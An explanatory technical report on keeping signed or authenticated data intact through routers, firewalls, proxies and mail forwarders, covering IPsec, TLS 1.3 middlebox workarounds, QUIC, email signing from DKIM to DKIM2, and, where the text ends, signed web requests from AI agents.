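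To use the header in practice, the two ends agree on a secret key and protect each packet with a message authentication code, as in tcpcrypt. This is weaker than a public-key signature in one respect, since anyone who can check the code can also create one, but the problem of choosing which parts of the packet to cover is the same.

Some fields have to change in transit. Each router subtracts one from a counter in the IP header to keep lost packets from circulating forever, so both ends treat the counter as zero when they compute the code, which is a simple canonical form. Each Hop-by-Hop option has a bit that shows whether routers may change its data, and if they may, both ends treat that data as zeros too. The addresses count as fixed, because the header is supposed to show who sent the packet.

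Address translators break that assumption. IPv4 has too few addresses, so a home router typically gives each device a private address and replaces that with its own public address in outgoing packets. The Authentication Header works with both IPv4 and IPv6, but this rewriting is routine on IPv4.

In a toy example, a laptop at 192.168.1.20 sends the number 300 to a server at 203.0.113.5, with the counter set to 64. The laptop computes a code by adding up the fields that the code covers, multiplying the sum by a secret key of 7, and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. For simplicity, it uses only the last number of each address. Real codes are far harder to forge. If the code covers all four fields, the sum is 20 + 5 + 64 + 300 = 389. Multiplying by 7 gives 2,723, which leaves a remainder of 97.

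The packet then passes through five routers, which reduce the counter to 59. In the last column of the table, one of them also replaces the laptop's address with 198.51.100.7.

| Fields covered | Code the laptop sends | Code the server computes, no translation | Code the server computes, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses, counter and data | 97 | 62 | 72 |
| Addresses and data | 53 | 53 | 63 |
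| Data only | 80 | 80 | 80 |

An authentication code that covers the whole IPv6 header fails on every path that includes a router, because routers change the hop limit. The Authentication Header excludes the fields that routers change, so it survives routers, but it covers the addresses and fails when a translator rewrites one. The server can tell only that the codes don't match, which would also happen if an attacker had changed the address. The translator can't compute a new code without the key, and with the key it could forge any message.

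The third design is a selective signature, which covers only chosen fields, as signatures on web requests do. The signature stays valid after the packet passes through the translator, but an attacker can change the source address without the server detecting it, so the server has to identify the laptop by its key.

### Wrapping the encrypted packet in UDP

IPsec's usual remedy is ESP, which encrypts the data and computes its authentication code over the ESP header and the encrypted contents, but not over the IP header in front of them. An address translator can therefore change the addresses without invalidating the code.

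Address translation is still a problem for ESP when several devices share one public address, because the translator uses port numbers to work out which device a reply belongs to. ESP has no port numbers of its own and encrypts those in the TCP header. Putting an ordinary UDP header in front of the ESP packet solves this. The translator can then rewrite the address and port as it does for any other UDP traffic, and the recipient removes the UDP header before checking the authentication code.

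The two ends check whether they need UDP while they are agreeing on keys. Each sends a hash of the address and port it believes it is using, and the other compares it with a hash of the address and port on the packet that arrived. If the hashes differ, there is an address translator on the path and both ends switch to UDP.

Translators soon drop idle UDP connections, so a device that uses this wrapping behind a translator sends a tiny packet about every 20 seconds to stay reachable. The TCP checksum also covers the IP addresses, and the translator cannot correct it inside an encrypted packet. The recipient has to repair or ignore the checksum, unless the sender encrypts a complete inner packet that has its own addresses, as virtual private networks commonly do.

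## TLS 1.3 and the equipment that blocked it

TLS travels as ordinary data inside TCP, so it avoids most of the problems that new packet headers face. But two computers must agree on keys before they can encrypt anything, and anyone on the path can read the first messages they exchange to do so. Many firewalls and proxies read these messages, and when engineers redesigned them for TLS 1.3, some of this equipment cut the connection.

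### Agreeing on a version

A TLS connection begins with a message called the ClientHello, in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports. Before TLS 1.3, this message also gave the newest version of TLS that the browser could use. These messages represent TLS 1.2 as 3.3 because TLS grew out of an older protocol, SSL 3.0. The server answers with a ServerHello containing the newest version that both sides support. If a browser sends 3.8 to a server that supports only TLS 1.2, the server should answer 3.3 and continue the handshake.

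Some servers disconnected instead, and Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* describes how browser makers handled them when introducing TLS 1.2. Refusing to connect would have broken too many websites, so most browsers retried a failed connection with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0 and finally SSL 3.0. A browser cannot tell a faulty server from an attacker who fakes a network failure, so an attacker could force a downgrade. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that reveals data encrypted under SSL 3.0. The retries exposed any connection whose two ends still supported SSL 3.0, even if they normally used a newer version. Browser makers dropped SSL 3.0 immediately, but Firefox kept the retries until 2015 and Chrome until 2016, when most of the faulty websites had repaired their servers.

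TLS 1.3 was supposed to use version number 3.4, but scans in 2016 found that over 3% of servers disconnected when they received that number. Sullivan points out that a mistake in version negotiation causes no failures until a newer version exists, so developers don't notice it. Browser makers didn't want to bring back the retries, so they accepted a proposal from David Benjamin, who works on Chrome, to leave the number in the ClientHello at 3.3 and list the real versions in a new extension, an optional field that older servers ignore. Most servers then fell back to TLS 1.2 as they should.

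### Trials on browser users

In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some users, and many more connections failed than expected. For some people TLS 1.2 worked on every website and TLS 1.3 on none, which suggested a fault near the user. Engineers traced the failures to widely used middleboxes, including some that only read the opening messages and never decrypted anything.

Later that year Eric Rescorla of Mozilla compared three companies' measurements of the added connection failures with TLS 1.3. The increase was minimal at Facebook, about 1.5% for Firefox and about 3.4% for Chrome. Some companies forced test connections while others watched normal traffic, and their users had different mixes of phones, home computers and office computers, so none of the figures is a rate for the whole internet. Rescorla saw two options, either bringing back a fallback to TLS 1.2 or adapting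 TLS 1.3 to the middleboxes.

### Making TLS 1.3 resemble TLS 1.2

Kyle Nekritz of Facebook suggested disguising TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2. Chrome's engineers tested versions of the disguise for months, and Facebook's engineers arrived at the same set of changes. A middlebox watching a disguised connection sees this:

1. The browser sends a ClientHello with the number 3.3 and a session ID, which in TLS 1.2 is a request to resume an earlier session. The browser has made up the ID, and the real version numbers are in the extension.
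2. The server sends a ServerHello that also has the number 3.3, with the real version in an extension. It repeats the session ID, which in TLS 1.2 means that it agrees to resume.
3. The server sends a ChangeCipherSpec message, which in TLS 1.2 announces that encryption is about to start. TLS 1.3 has no use for this message, and the browser ignores it.
4. The browser sends a ChangeCipherSpec of its own, which the server ignores, and the rest is encrypted.

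A resumed TLS 1.2 session is a good disguise for TLS 1.3 because it doesn't include the server's certificate, so a middlebox has no reason to expect one. In a new TLS 1.2 session, the server sends its certificate unencrypted, and a middlebox may wait for it. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so the middlebox wouldn't see it. Rescorla called the changes needed for the disguise "a bit annoying but basically superficial", since they leave the cryptography alone.

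Rescorla (2017), in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, tested the disguise on 2% of the people using the American English beta of Firefox. He chose that group because the test site was Gmail, which some other countries often block. Each browser tried to fetch a small file from Gmail five times each with TLS 1.2, the TLS 1.3 draft and a disguised TLS 1.3, in shuffled order. A variant counted as working if any of its five tries succeeded. Because the repeated tries filter out passing network trouble and all three variants were tested on the same connection, the remaining failures mostly reflect lasting blockage.

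Of the 160,809 browsers that finished, 2,549 failed with TLS 1.2, 4,743 with plain TLS 1.3 and 2,615 with the disguise. The gap between TLS 1.2 and plain TLS 1.3 was far too large to be due to chance. The disguise failed on 66 more browsers than TLS 1.2 did, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.36).

The table gives the share of failures in each trial.

| Trial | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 without full disguise | TLS 1.3 with disguise |
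|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome to Gmail, February 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% | Not tested |
| Firefox to Cloudflare, February 2017 | 2.2% | 3.9% | Not tested |
| Chrome, later in 2017 | 1.4% | Not reported | 1.2% |
| Firefox Beta to Gmail, November–December 2017 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Firefox Nightly to Facebook, December 2017 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The last row comes from *More compatibility measurement results* (Rescorla, 2017), and none of its differences are significant. That month's TLS 1.3 draft already included part of the disguise for everyone, which may explain why the version without the full disguise did well. Failures were high in all three columns partly because the sample included users in China and Vietnam, where blocking was common for every version.

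TLS 1.3's middlebox compatibility mode, which disguises its handshake as that of an older version, has outlasted the emergency that prompted it. OpenSSL's *Implement session id TLSv1.3 middlebox compatibility mode* turned it on by default in that widely used TLS library, with a note that a later version might not. The revised standard by Rescorla (2026) still has an appendix on it. The strategy worked, and over 93% of Cloudflare's visitors were using TLS 1.3 by January 2025, according to Ahmad (2025) in *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for Post-Quantum Compatibility*. The IETF's July 2026 guidance, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (2026), makes TLS 1.3 compulsory for new designs.

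### A firewall that rewrote half a message

In December 2017 Google turned on disguised TLS 1.3 for 95% of Chrome 63 users. Google had not previously named the products that caused trouble, but Benjamin (2017) named several in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* because other companies were about to deploy TLS 1.3 and would run into them too.

One was Cisco's Firepower firewall, which the Chrome team bought after a user reported problems. In a mode called "Decrypt - Resign", the firewall terminates TLS, so it should have sent the website its own ClientHello, listing only what it supported. Instead, it edited the browser's ClientHello. It deleted unfamiliar encryption methods but forwarded unfamiliar extensions, including the browser's list of supported TLS versions and the key share, which is the public half of a key the browser has just generated.

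The website's server therefore received an offer of TLS 1.3 from a firewall that couldn't use it. The firewall didn't have the private key that matched the key share, and the methods it had deleted would have included those of TLS 1.3. If it had removed everything unfamiliar, the server would have chosen TLS 1.2 and the page would have loaded. If it had forwarded the message unchanged, the browser and the server could have used TLS 1.3, but the firewall couldn't have inspected the traffic.

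Benjamin also warned of a problem that would appear later. The firewall copied the random number from the server's TLS ServerHello instead of generating its own. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but is asked for TLS 1.2 puts a fixed marker in that number. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 treats the marker as a sign of a forced downgrade and disconnects. By copying the marker into its own TLS 1.2 connection with the browser, the firewall would cause the browser to disconnect even when no attacker was present.

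Web pages on some Canon printers stopped loading for a different reason. The printers' TLS library already used number 40 for an experimental extension, and the TLS 1.3 draft had assigned the same number to the key share. Benjamin suggested renumbering the key share because printer owners rarely install updates, and the final standard uses 51.

### Greasing

Thomson and Pauly argue that the TLS failures are typical. An extension point is a place where a protocol leaves room for new values, such as a version number or a list of options. Thomson and Pauly found that unused extension points fail most often, however carefully the designers specified them. Even a field that allows several values can ossify if those values never change. Adam Langley, a cryptographer whom Sullivan cites, compared such a field to a door hinge that rusts because people rarely open the door.

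Benjamin's remedy for TLS is greasing, or regularly sending values reserved to never have a meaning, to keep equipment tolerant of unknown ones. The browser picks one of these values at random and adds it to a list in its ClientHello, such as the list of encryption methods. A correct server skips it. A server that disconnects on unknown values fails with a popular browser while its developers are still testing it, rather than years later when a real new value appears.

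Pardue (2023), in *Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability*, explains how greasing can go wrong. If senders always use the same value, developers may write software that expects only that value, which ossifies the grease itself. If the reserved numbers sit in one block, developers can filter them out without handling unknown values in general. Pardue recommends reserving many numbers spread over the range and choosing among them at random, which is hard when a field has only 256 possible values.

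Greasing also has limits that better numbering can't fix. It works on lists, where a meaningless value can sit next to real ones. It doesn't work on the old TLS version field, which held only the highest supported version, because a made-up high number would have signaled support for every real version below it. Sullivan adds that greasing was meant for servers rather than middleboxes, and it missed the Canon printers because they misread one particular number. Thomson and Pauly consider greasing proven in some cases with TLS but not in general. Browsers now rely on it heavily, though. Mansfeld and Inden (2026) report in *A Browser's Perspective* that Firefox negotiates Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the website's name from the network, on only about 0.3% of TLS handshakes. Almost all the others carry grease, so equipment is exposed to the feature's format long before most websites support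 it.

Real use keeps a protocol open to extension better than sending dummy values does. Engineers keep adding headers to email and web requests, and software generally ignores the ones it doesn't need, so Thomson and Pauly saw no significant barrier to new ones. That is encouraging for the three headers that hold an AI agent's signature. However, SIP, a protocol for setting up internet phone calls, has the same header design, and new SIP headers don't reliably arrive. Many SIP calls pass through intermediaries that act as an endpoint on each side and generally handle only the fields they know. A proxy that terminates TLS also acts as an endpoint on each side, so it could drop unfamiliar headers too.

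### Hiding the header in QUIC

QUIC does the work of both TCP and TLS and is the basis for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. It hides almost all of the protocol from middleboxes. Its designers put it inside UDP, as IPsec's engineers did with ESP, because middleboxes would have blocked a wholly new kind of packet. They also encrypted QUIC's own fields so that network equipment can't interfere with them and cause ossification (APNIC Labs, 2025). Anyone can read TCP's sequence numbers, acknowledgements and options, but QUIC encrypts the equivalents, and an altered packet fails its authentication check. Multipath TCP needed a fallback for each kind of tampering with its options, whereas middleboxes can't find QUIC's options to edit them.

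QUIC also doesn't need middlebox compatibility mode, which makes a TLS 1.3 handshake look like TLS 1.2. A 2020 change to QUIC's draft standard, *Prohibit TLS 1.3 middlebox compatibility mode*, proposed banning the mode because its ChangeCipherSpec message is redundant in TLS 1.3 and QUIC never uses that message.

QUIC still depends on one exposed field, ECN, a mark in the IP header that lets routers signal congestion without discarding packets. In July 2026, Mansfeld and Inden used data from Firefox's roughly 200 million monthly users and found that networks removed the ECN marks on about 38% of QUIC connections. On another 2%, packets with the marks disappeared. Middleboxes evidently still strip fields they can access, and QUIC's encrypted fields survive because middleboxes can't access them.

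A network that can't inspect QUIC can still block UDP, which forces the browser to use TCP. Joras (2025), an engineer at Meta, reported that networks definitely blocked QUIC on a low single-digit percentage of Meta's connection attempts, mostly in networks already known for it. In the same discussion, Yaroslav Rosomakho said that some operators block QUIC out of caution, while others run guest Wi-Fi that allows only a few kinds of traffic, or filters that read the website's name from the ClientHello and can't do so with QUIC. Governments may also block QUIC. APNIC Labs (2025) found signs of national blocking in Iran, where it has been on and off for several years, and in China, where its effects differ between networks.

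Blocking explains only a small part of why QUIC's share of web traffic is modest. Almost 90% of Meta's web traffic uses HTTP/3, because Meta controls both its apps and its servers, but only about 17% of Firefox page loads do. Many websites don't support HTTP/3, and most of those that do announce it only after the browser has connected in another way. When a network blocks QUIC, the user loses some speed but keeps TLS encryption, so falling back does much less harm than it would with tcpcrypt.

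### Equipment that holds the keys

Encryption only stops equipment that lacks the keys, so it doesn't stop a CDN, inspecting proxy or AI relay that is authorised to decrypt. Key pinning in browsers doesn't prevent inspection either. Durumeric and colleagues noted in 2017 that Chrome, Firefox and Safari enforced pinned keys only for certificate authorities that came with the browser or operating system, and skipped the check for authorities that an administrator had added.

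Durumeric and colleagues estimated how common inspection is by checking 7.75 billion handshakes from 2015 and 2016 for mismatches between the ClientHello and the browser named in the web request. Each browser writes its ClientHello with certain options in a certain order. A proxy that opens a new connection to the website writes its own ClientHello, but the web request inside still names the original browser. If a request names Chrome and the ClientHello lists an extension that Chrome has never supported, something has intercepted the connection.

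"The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception" found interception on 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of connections to a group of online shops and 10.9% of connections to Cloudflare from large consumer networks in the United States. Firefox had the lowest rate, probably because it keeps its own list of trusted certificate authorities and some antivirus programs don't intercept its traffic. The Cloudflare figure was 31% before filtering because it included bots that pretend to be browsers. The method misses any proxy that closely copies the browser's ClientHello. Among intercepted shop connections where the researchers could identify the product responsible, antivirus programs accounted for 58%, corporate proxies for 35% and malware for 1%.

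Most of these products made connections less secure. Interception weakened 97% of the affected Firefox connections, 54% of those to Cloudflare and 32% of those to the shops. Eleven of the twelve corporate products tested with default settings left connections open to known attacks. Users cannot notice this, because the browser can check only its own connection to the proxy.

In *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, Fisher and Valenta repeated the measurement at Cloudflare in March 2019 and found interception on 11.3% of connections, or 18.6% of those with a recognisable browser name. They concluded that little had changed in two years. The comparison is rougher than they suggest, because their sample came from Cloudflare's overall traffic and the earlier 10.9% came only from American consumer networks. Both figures predate the widespread use of TLS 1.3. Fisher and Valenta also warned that older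 inspection equipment can keep a connection on an old version of TLS when the browser and the website both support a newer one.

### Longer handshakes since 2024

A new change to TLS has shown how much intolerance remains. A future quantum computer could break the key exchange that TLS has long used, and an attacker could record traffic now and decrypt it then. Browsers have therefore added ML-KEM, a post-quantum method formerly called Kyber. The browser's traditional key share takes 32 bytes, while the usual ML-KEM one takes 1,184, so the ClientHello no longer fits into a single packet of about 1,500 bytes. Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography* reports that splitting the message made TLS handshakes in desktop Chrome 4% slower at the median.

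TLS has always allowed a ClientHello to span several packets, but this was so rare that some developers assumed it would never happen. Some servers disconnect if the first packet contains only part of the message, and firewalls have similar faults. In a trial limited to websites whose names start with "a", Chromium engineers found bugs in Fortigate devices, and possibly in those of Palo Alto Networks. They chose this limit so that they could recognise related bug reports by their pattern. When Chrome 124 later turned on the new method in 2024, a firewall from Versa Networks dropped connections if the two halves of the ClientHello arrived in the wrong order. The company released a fix in March 2025 and until then advised users to turn the feature off in their browsers.

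Cloudflare scanned the websites behind its network and found that about 0.34% of servers were incompatible with post-quantum key shares. Ahmad reports that only 0.02% of servers consistently failed because of the split message, while 0.32% failed at a step meant to make the change safe. A browser can begin with a traditional key share, and a server that prefers ML-KEM can ask it to send another ClientHello. The TLS 1.3 standard requires software to support this request, but some servers rejected the second ClientHello. The fault had stayed hidden because few connections had needed one, as Thomson and Pauly would predict.

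These rates are much lower than the 3% of servers that rejected TLS 1.3's version number in 2016, although the scans covered different servers. Ahmad partly credits greasing, because it had already led most servers to skip key-exchange methods they didn't recognize. A handful still accepted only the methods written into their code. Google (2024) announced that Chrome would drop the experimental version of Kyber once the standard version was ready, partly so that servers wouldn't come to depend on the experiment.

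*The state of the post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2024) reports that nearly 2% of TLS 1.3 connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum cryptography. By January 2025 the share was over 30%. Signatures will be harder to replace, because a typical website visit involves five of them and the post-quantum ones are large. Five signatures with the standard method ML-DSA-44 would add 14,724 bytes. When Cloudflare tested longer certificate chains, more requests went missing once the chains passed about 10 and 30 kilobytes, which suggests that some clients or middleboxes can't handle them.

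## Email signatures after mailing lists and forwarders

QUIC can use encryption to keep middleboxes out because they don't need to read its fields to deliver the data. Email can't do the same, since every mail server that handles a message reads its headers, and some servers are supposed to change the message. A university forwards its graduates' mail to their new addresses, a company's filter removes dangerous attachments, and a mailing list adds its name to the subject line and an unsubscribe link at the bottom. Engineers have worked for nearly twenty years on signatures that still verify after such handling.

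### Signing a message with DKIM

Email has no built-in check on the sender's address, so anyone can send a message that appears to come from somebody else. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which dates from 2007, lets the owner of a domain such as example.com sign its mail. When Ana sends a message from ana@example.com, her provider's server does the following:

1. It puts the body of the message into a canonical form and hashes it.
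2. It chooses which headers to protect, usually including the sender's address and the subject, and puts those into a canonical form too.
3. It signs the chosen headers together with the body hash, and adds the signature to the message as a new header. This header also names the domain, the protected headers and the key.

The domain publishes its public key in the domain name system (DNS). If the key is called "mail", the receiving server looks it up at `mail._domainkey.example.com`, then recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The sending and receiving providers need no earlier contact, because whoever controls the domain's DNS records also controls the key. Servers along the way can add headers because the signature covers only selected parts of the message.

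DKIM has two canonical forms, simple and relaxed. The simple form keeps the text as it is, except for ignoring empty lines at the end of the body. The relaxed form also ignores spaces at the ends of lines, treats several spaces in a row as one, and rejoins a header that a server has folded over several lines.

Suppose the body of Ana's message is "The meeting is at 10." It has 21 characters and the line break adds two bytes, so the server hashes 23 bytes. If another server adds a second line break at the end, the body grows to 25 bytes, but both canonical forms drop the empty line. The recipient hashes the same 23 bytes and the signature verifies. If a mailing list instead adds the line "Unsubscribe: lists.example.org", the body grows to 55 bytes. Neither form removes visible text, so the recipient gets a different hash.

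| Change on the way | Simple form | Relaxed form |
|---|---|---|
| Empty line added at the end of the body | Verifies | Verifies |
| Long subject folded onto two lines | Fails | Verifies |
| Two spaces in the body reduced to one | Fails | Verifies |
| Paragraph in the body broken into shorter lines | Fails | Fails |
| List's name added to the subject | Fails | Fails |
| Footer added to the body | Fails | Fails |

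A signer can also limit the signature to the first part of the body, here the first 23 bytes, so that an added footer doesn't break it, but then anyone else can also add text without breaking it. *Interoperability Issues between Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Martin, Lear and colleagues, 2016) reports that, for security reasons, senders seldom use this option. It adds that lists usually do more than append text, especially to messages with several parts. Some ordinary mail servers also cause failures by re-encoding accented characters, correcting badly formatted dates or removing suspicious content, and neither canonical form allows for these changes.

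DKIM is common, at least among large senders. Google reported in December 2013 that about 77% of the mail reaching Gmail had a DKIM signature. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that 28.1% of the million most popular web domains used DKIM, and that 2.9% of those had set it up wrongly. These figures don't measure how many valid signatures break in transit.

### DMARC and the mailing lists of 2014

A broken DKIM signature does little harm by itself, because the DKIM standard advises receivers to treat the message as if it were unsigned. DKIM alone therefore doesn't stop forgery, because a forger can leave the signature out. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) gives receivers a reason to expect mail to be authenticated. It combines DKIM with the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), in which a domain lists the servers that may send its mail. SPF checks the address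 that receives undeliverable mail, which can differ from the visible sender address. A message passes DMARC if either check succeeds for the domain in the visible address. The domain's owner also publishes a policy, which can ask receivers to take no action on failing messages, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

A policy of rejection suits a bank, whose mail goes straight to its customers. In April 2014 Yahoo adopted one for its users' personal mail, to stop spammers who were forging their addresses, and AOL followed within weeks. Mailing lists across the internet then began to lose messages and members. If example.com is a provider with such a policy, and Ana posts to a list that Ben reads through another provider, the failure goes like this:

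1. The list adds its footer, so Ana's DKIM signature fails.
2. The list sends the message from its own server with its own return address. SPF succeeds, but for lists.example.org and not for example.com.
3. Neither check has succeeded for Ana's domain, so Ben's provider rejects the message as example.com has asked.
4. The list's software takes the rejection as a sign that Ben's address no longer works, and eventually unsubscribes him.

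Ben loses his subscription because of a policy that Ana's provider chose and a footer that the list added. Many lists now avoid this by replacing the sender's address, so that Ben sees, for example, "Ana via Team list" with the address team@lists.example.org. The message then passes DMARC as the list's own mail. But a private reply may go to everyone on the list, and mail filters treat all the members as one sender. Ben's provider also can no longer verify Ana's identity. Her name appears only in the display name, the free text before the address, which DMARC doesn't cover. *DMARC* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current version of the standard, describes false display names as an increasingly common attack, so this workaround makes people rely on the part of the sender line that is easiest to fake.

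A list can instead stop changing messages, which keeps the signature valid but means giving up the footer and the subject tag. Receivers can also override the policy for lists they know, if they can reliably recognise them.

The IETF group that revised DMARC argued over whether to forbid domains whose users post to mailing lists from asking receivers to reject mail that fails DMARC. In *Dmarcbis way forward* (2023), one member argued for a ban because these policies harm uninvolved third parties, but would accept a recommendation against them for the sake of agreement. Jim Fenton (2024), in *Discussion Thread for Issue 155*, thought the problem went beyond lists. His university's forwarder broke the signatures on mail forwarded to him, and no sender could know that or prevent it. He concluded that asking for rejection is never safe, except perhaps within a closed group of domains.

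The IETF published the new version of DMARC in May 2026 and moved it onto its formal standards track (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). The group settled on a recommendation to senders. The standard also tells receivers not to reject a message solely because the sender's domain asks for it, according to The Rejected Folder's *RFC 9989, 9990, 9991 (May 2026) explained*. A request for rejection is now officially one piece of evidence among several, so Ben's provider must decide for itself whether a failed message came from a list or a forger.

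### Vouching for the original with ARC

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to give Ben's provider that evidence. Andersen, Long and colleagues call it a "chain of custody" in *Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (2018), and the IETF published it as an experiment in 2019. Each participating forwarder adds three headers. The first records the results of the checks made when the message arrived, for instance that Ana's signature was valid. The second is a signature over the message as forwarded, including the footer. The third is a seal, a signature over all the ARC headers so far, which prevents later forwarders from editing the history without detection. When Ana's message fails DMARC at Ben's provider, the provider can see from the list's record that the message passed before the list changed it, and accept it.

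But the record is only the list's claim that Ana's signature was valid on arrival. A spammer can write a message in Ana's name, record that her signature was valid, and sign and seal the result with the key of a domain the spammer owns. The chain will still verify, so Ben's provider has to decide which forwarders to trust, and there are too many for it to know them all. ARC also doesn't record what a forwarder changed, so the provider can't tell an added footer from a rewritten message.

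*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) recommends ending the ARC experiment. Adams and Levine report that ARC worked between servers run by a single organisation. Between organisations, receivers needed a reputation system for forwarders, and nobody built one for the whole internet in about ten years. Even early adopters used fixed lists of forwarders they trusted. Such lists work between partners but don't scale, and they give attackers a reason to break into a trusted forwarder or imitate one. Adams and Levine advise receivers not to base delivery decisions on a valid ARC chain unless they have separate grounds for trusting the signers.

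Their document was still a draft in October 2026, and ARC remains in use. Seth Blank (2026), one of ARC's editors, wrote in January that he had seen evidence of strong adoption. By February he was comfortable retiring ARC before a successor was ready, as he said in a message that Brotman (2026) quotes in *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*. The email company CaptainDNS, in *ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (2026), argues that ARC is still required in practice for bulk mail to Apple's iCloud and for forwarding to Gmail. That is compatible with Adams and Levine's account, since a few very large receivers, unlike most others, have the resources to judge forwarders.

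### Recording changes in DKIM2

DKIM2, the proposed successor to both DKIM and ARC, requires forwarders to record their changes in enough detail for the recipient to undo them. The recipient can then attribute each version of a message to the domain that signed it (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025, *DKIM2*). The latest specification, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, is a draft from 1 November 2026.

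Ana's provider adds two headers under DKIM2. One contains hashes of the message's headers and body. The other contains a signature, the time, and the addresses between which this copy is travelling, in this case Ana's and the list's. The list then changes the subject to "[Team] Agenda for Monday", adds its one-line footer, and attaches a second pair of headers. These include the hashes of the new version and a recipe for getting back to the old one:

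`{"h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Agenda for Monday"]}]}, "b": [{"c": [1, 1]}]}`

The part marked "h" restores headers and the part marked "b" restores the body. A "d" step supplies text, and a "c" step copies a range of lines from the message as it arrived. This recipe replaces the subject with the original one and keeps only the first line of the body. Ben's provider can now check the whole history:

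1. It verifies the list's signature and confirms that the message matches the list's hashes.
2. It follows the recipe, which gives back Ana's subject and her 23-byte body.
3. It hashes that version and compares the result with the hashes from Ana's provider.
4. It verifies the signature from Ana's provider with the key that example.com publishes in DNS.

The list no longer has to replace Ana's address, because example.com's signature covers it. The spammer's trick against ARC fails at the fourth step, because a false record of Ana's signature is no use without the signature itself. The recipe and the list's signature amount to a transform receipt, a signed statement by an intermediary of what it changed. Some designs for signing AI models' replies rely on the same idea.

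DKIM2 is stricter than DKIM about undeclared changes. It always uses the simple form for the body, so a server that removes a double space must record that change too. It ignores differences in spacing and folding in headers, but the signer no longer chooses which headers to sign. The signature covers almost all of them, and the exceptions are mainly headers that servers routinely add in transit.

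A message can pass every check and still be unsafe, because a list could add a link to a fraudulent website and describe the addition accurately. Clayton and colleagues state that a pass means only that the message has no undeclared modifications and took a plausible path. Unlike with ARC, Ben's provider can see which text came from the list and blame the list for it rather than Ana.

Some changes are impractical to undo. A recipe can easily remove an added footer, but to restore deleted text it has to contain that text. If a security filter removed an infected attachment, a full recipe would put the attachment back into the message. The draft therefore lets a forwarder declare that the earlier body can't be recreated, but it has no equivalent for headers. Such a message can't pass full verification, and the receiver decides whether to accept it. Clayton and colleagues expect this only where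 the receiver has a contract with the company that runs the filter, so the receiver falls back on trusting a known intermediary, as with ARC.

DKIM2 also addresses replay attacks, in which an attacker gets a provider to sign one unwanted message, then resends it unchanged to millions of people. Each copy passes DKIM verification because a DKIM signature needn't name the recipient. In DKIM2, each signature names the sender and recipient for its hop, and receivers don't treat a message as fully verified if any of its signatures is more than 14 days old. A forwarder that sends copies to several addresses must declare this with a flag, which helps large providers spot undeclared copies.

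All this depends on the cooperation of the systems that handle the mail. A list that adds a footer without a recipe breaks a DKIM2 signature, just as it breaks a DKIM one. Even a forwarder that changes nothing causes a mismatch if it redirects the message to a new address without adding a signature, although Gondwana and colleagues suggest that, during the transition, receivers could keep track of the addresses that forward to them. A forwarder can also delete all the DKIM2 headers and start a new chain, but the new signature must match the visible sender's address, so a list that did this would have to replace Ana's address again. A message with no DKIM2 headers counts only as unsigned, and the receiver still needs something like a DMARC policy to know that it should have been signed.

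The draft has no version number because its designers consider it "essentially impossible to change version numbers" in email. Any incompatible successor would use new header names. The draft also supports the post-quantum signature method ML-DSA-44, whose 3,228-character signatures fit in an email header.

DKIM2 is not yet a standard. In July 2026 the working group was about seven months behind schedule, according to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2*, but programmers had shown that three separate implementations worked together. Domain owners will be able to keep their existing DKIM keys. The recipes may be the hardest part to deploy. *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface* (Moccia, 2026) proposes making the body recipes optional so that operators can add the rest of DKIM2 through the plug-in interface that mail servers already have. Under that profile, a recipient could still trace who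 had handled Ana's message, but if the list left out the body recipes, the recipient couldn't remove the footer to check what she wrote.

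## Signed requests from AI agents passing through proxies and CDNs

Some companies that run AI agents now sign their agents' web requests, much as an email provider signs mail for its whole domain. The signature should let a website identify which company runs the agent.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose an identifier for each agent instance, meaning one running copy of an agent with its own user, history and tools. Copies of the same agent can behave differently, so a website may want to block one and serve another. After an incident, investigators could use the identifier to connect an agent's actions on several websites, or to trace helper agents back to the agent that started them. Chan and colleagues also want a way to link an agent to a legally responsible person or company, much as number plates and registries link cars to drivers. The link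 need not be public, and a trusted third party could hold it until someone has grounds to request it.

Websites now rely mostly on evidence weaker than signatures. A program can put any name in the User-Agent header, where browsers and bots identify themselves. Even an honest agent may have to give a browser's name there so that pages display properly. An IP address can change, and several users can share one. If an agent's operator rents servers from a cloud company, the address belongs to that company, and little connects it to the operator. Login tokens are stronger evidence, but each works with only one service, so they can't link an agent's activity across websites.

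### A signed request

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, describes Web Bot Auth, which applies the general web signing standard by Backman and colleagues to bots and agents. An IETF working group adopted the draft as its first document in September 2026, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, but it is not yet a finished standard.

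Suppose the office manager's agent belongs to a company at agent.example and is looking for laptops at shop.example. A minimal signed request looks like this:

```
GET /laptops?size=15&max=900 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126700;
    keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U";
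    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:...:
```

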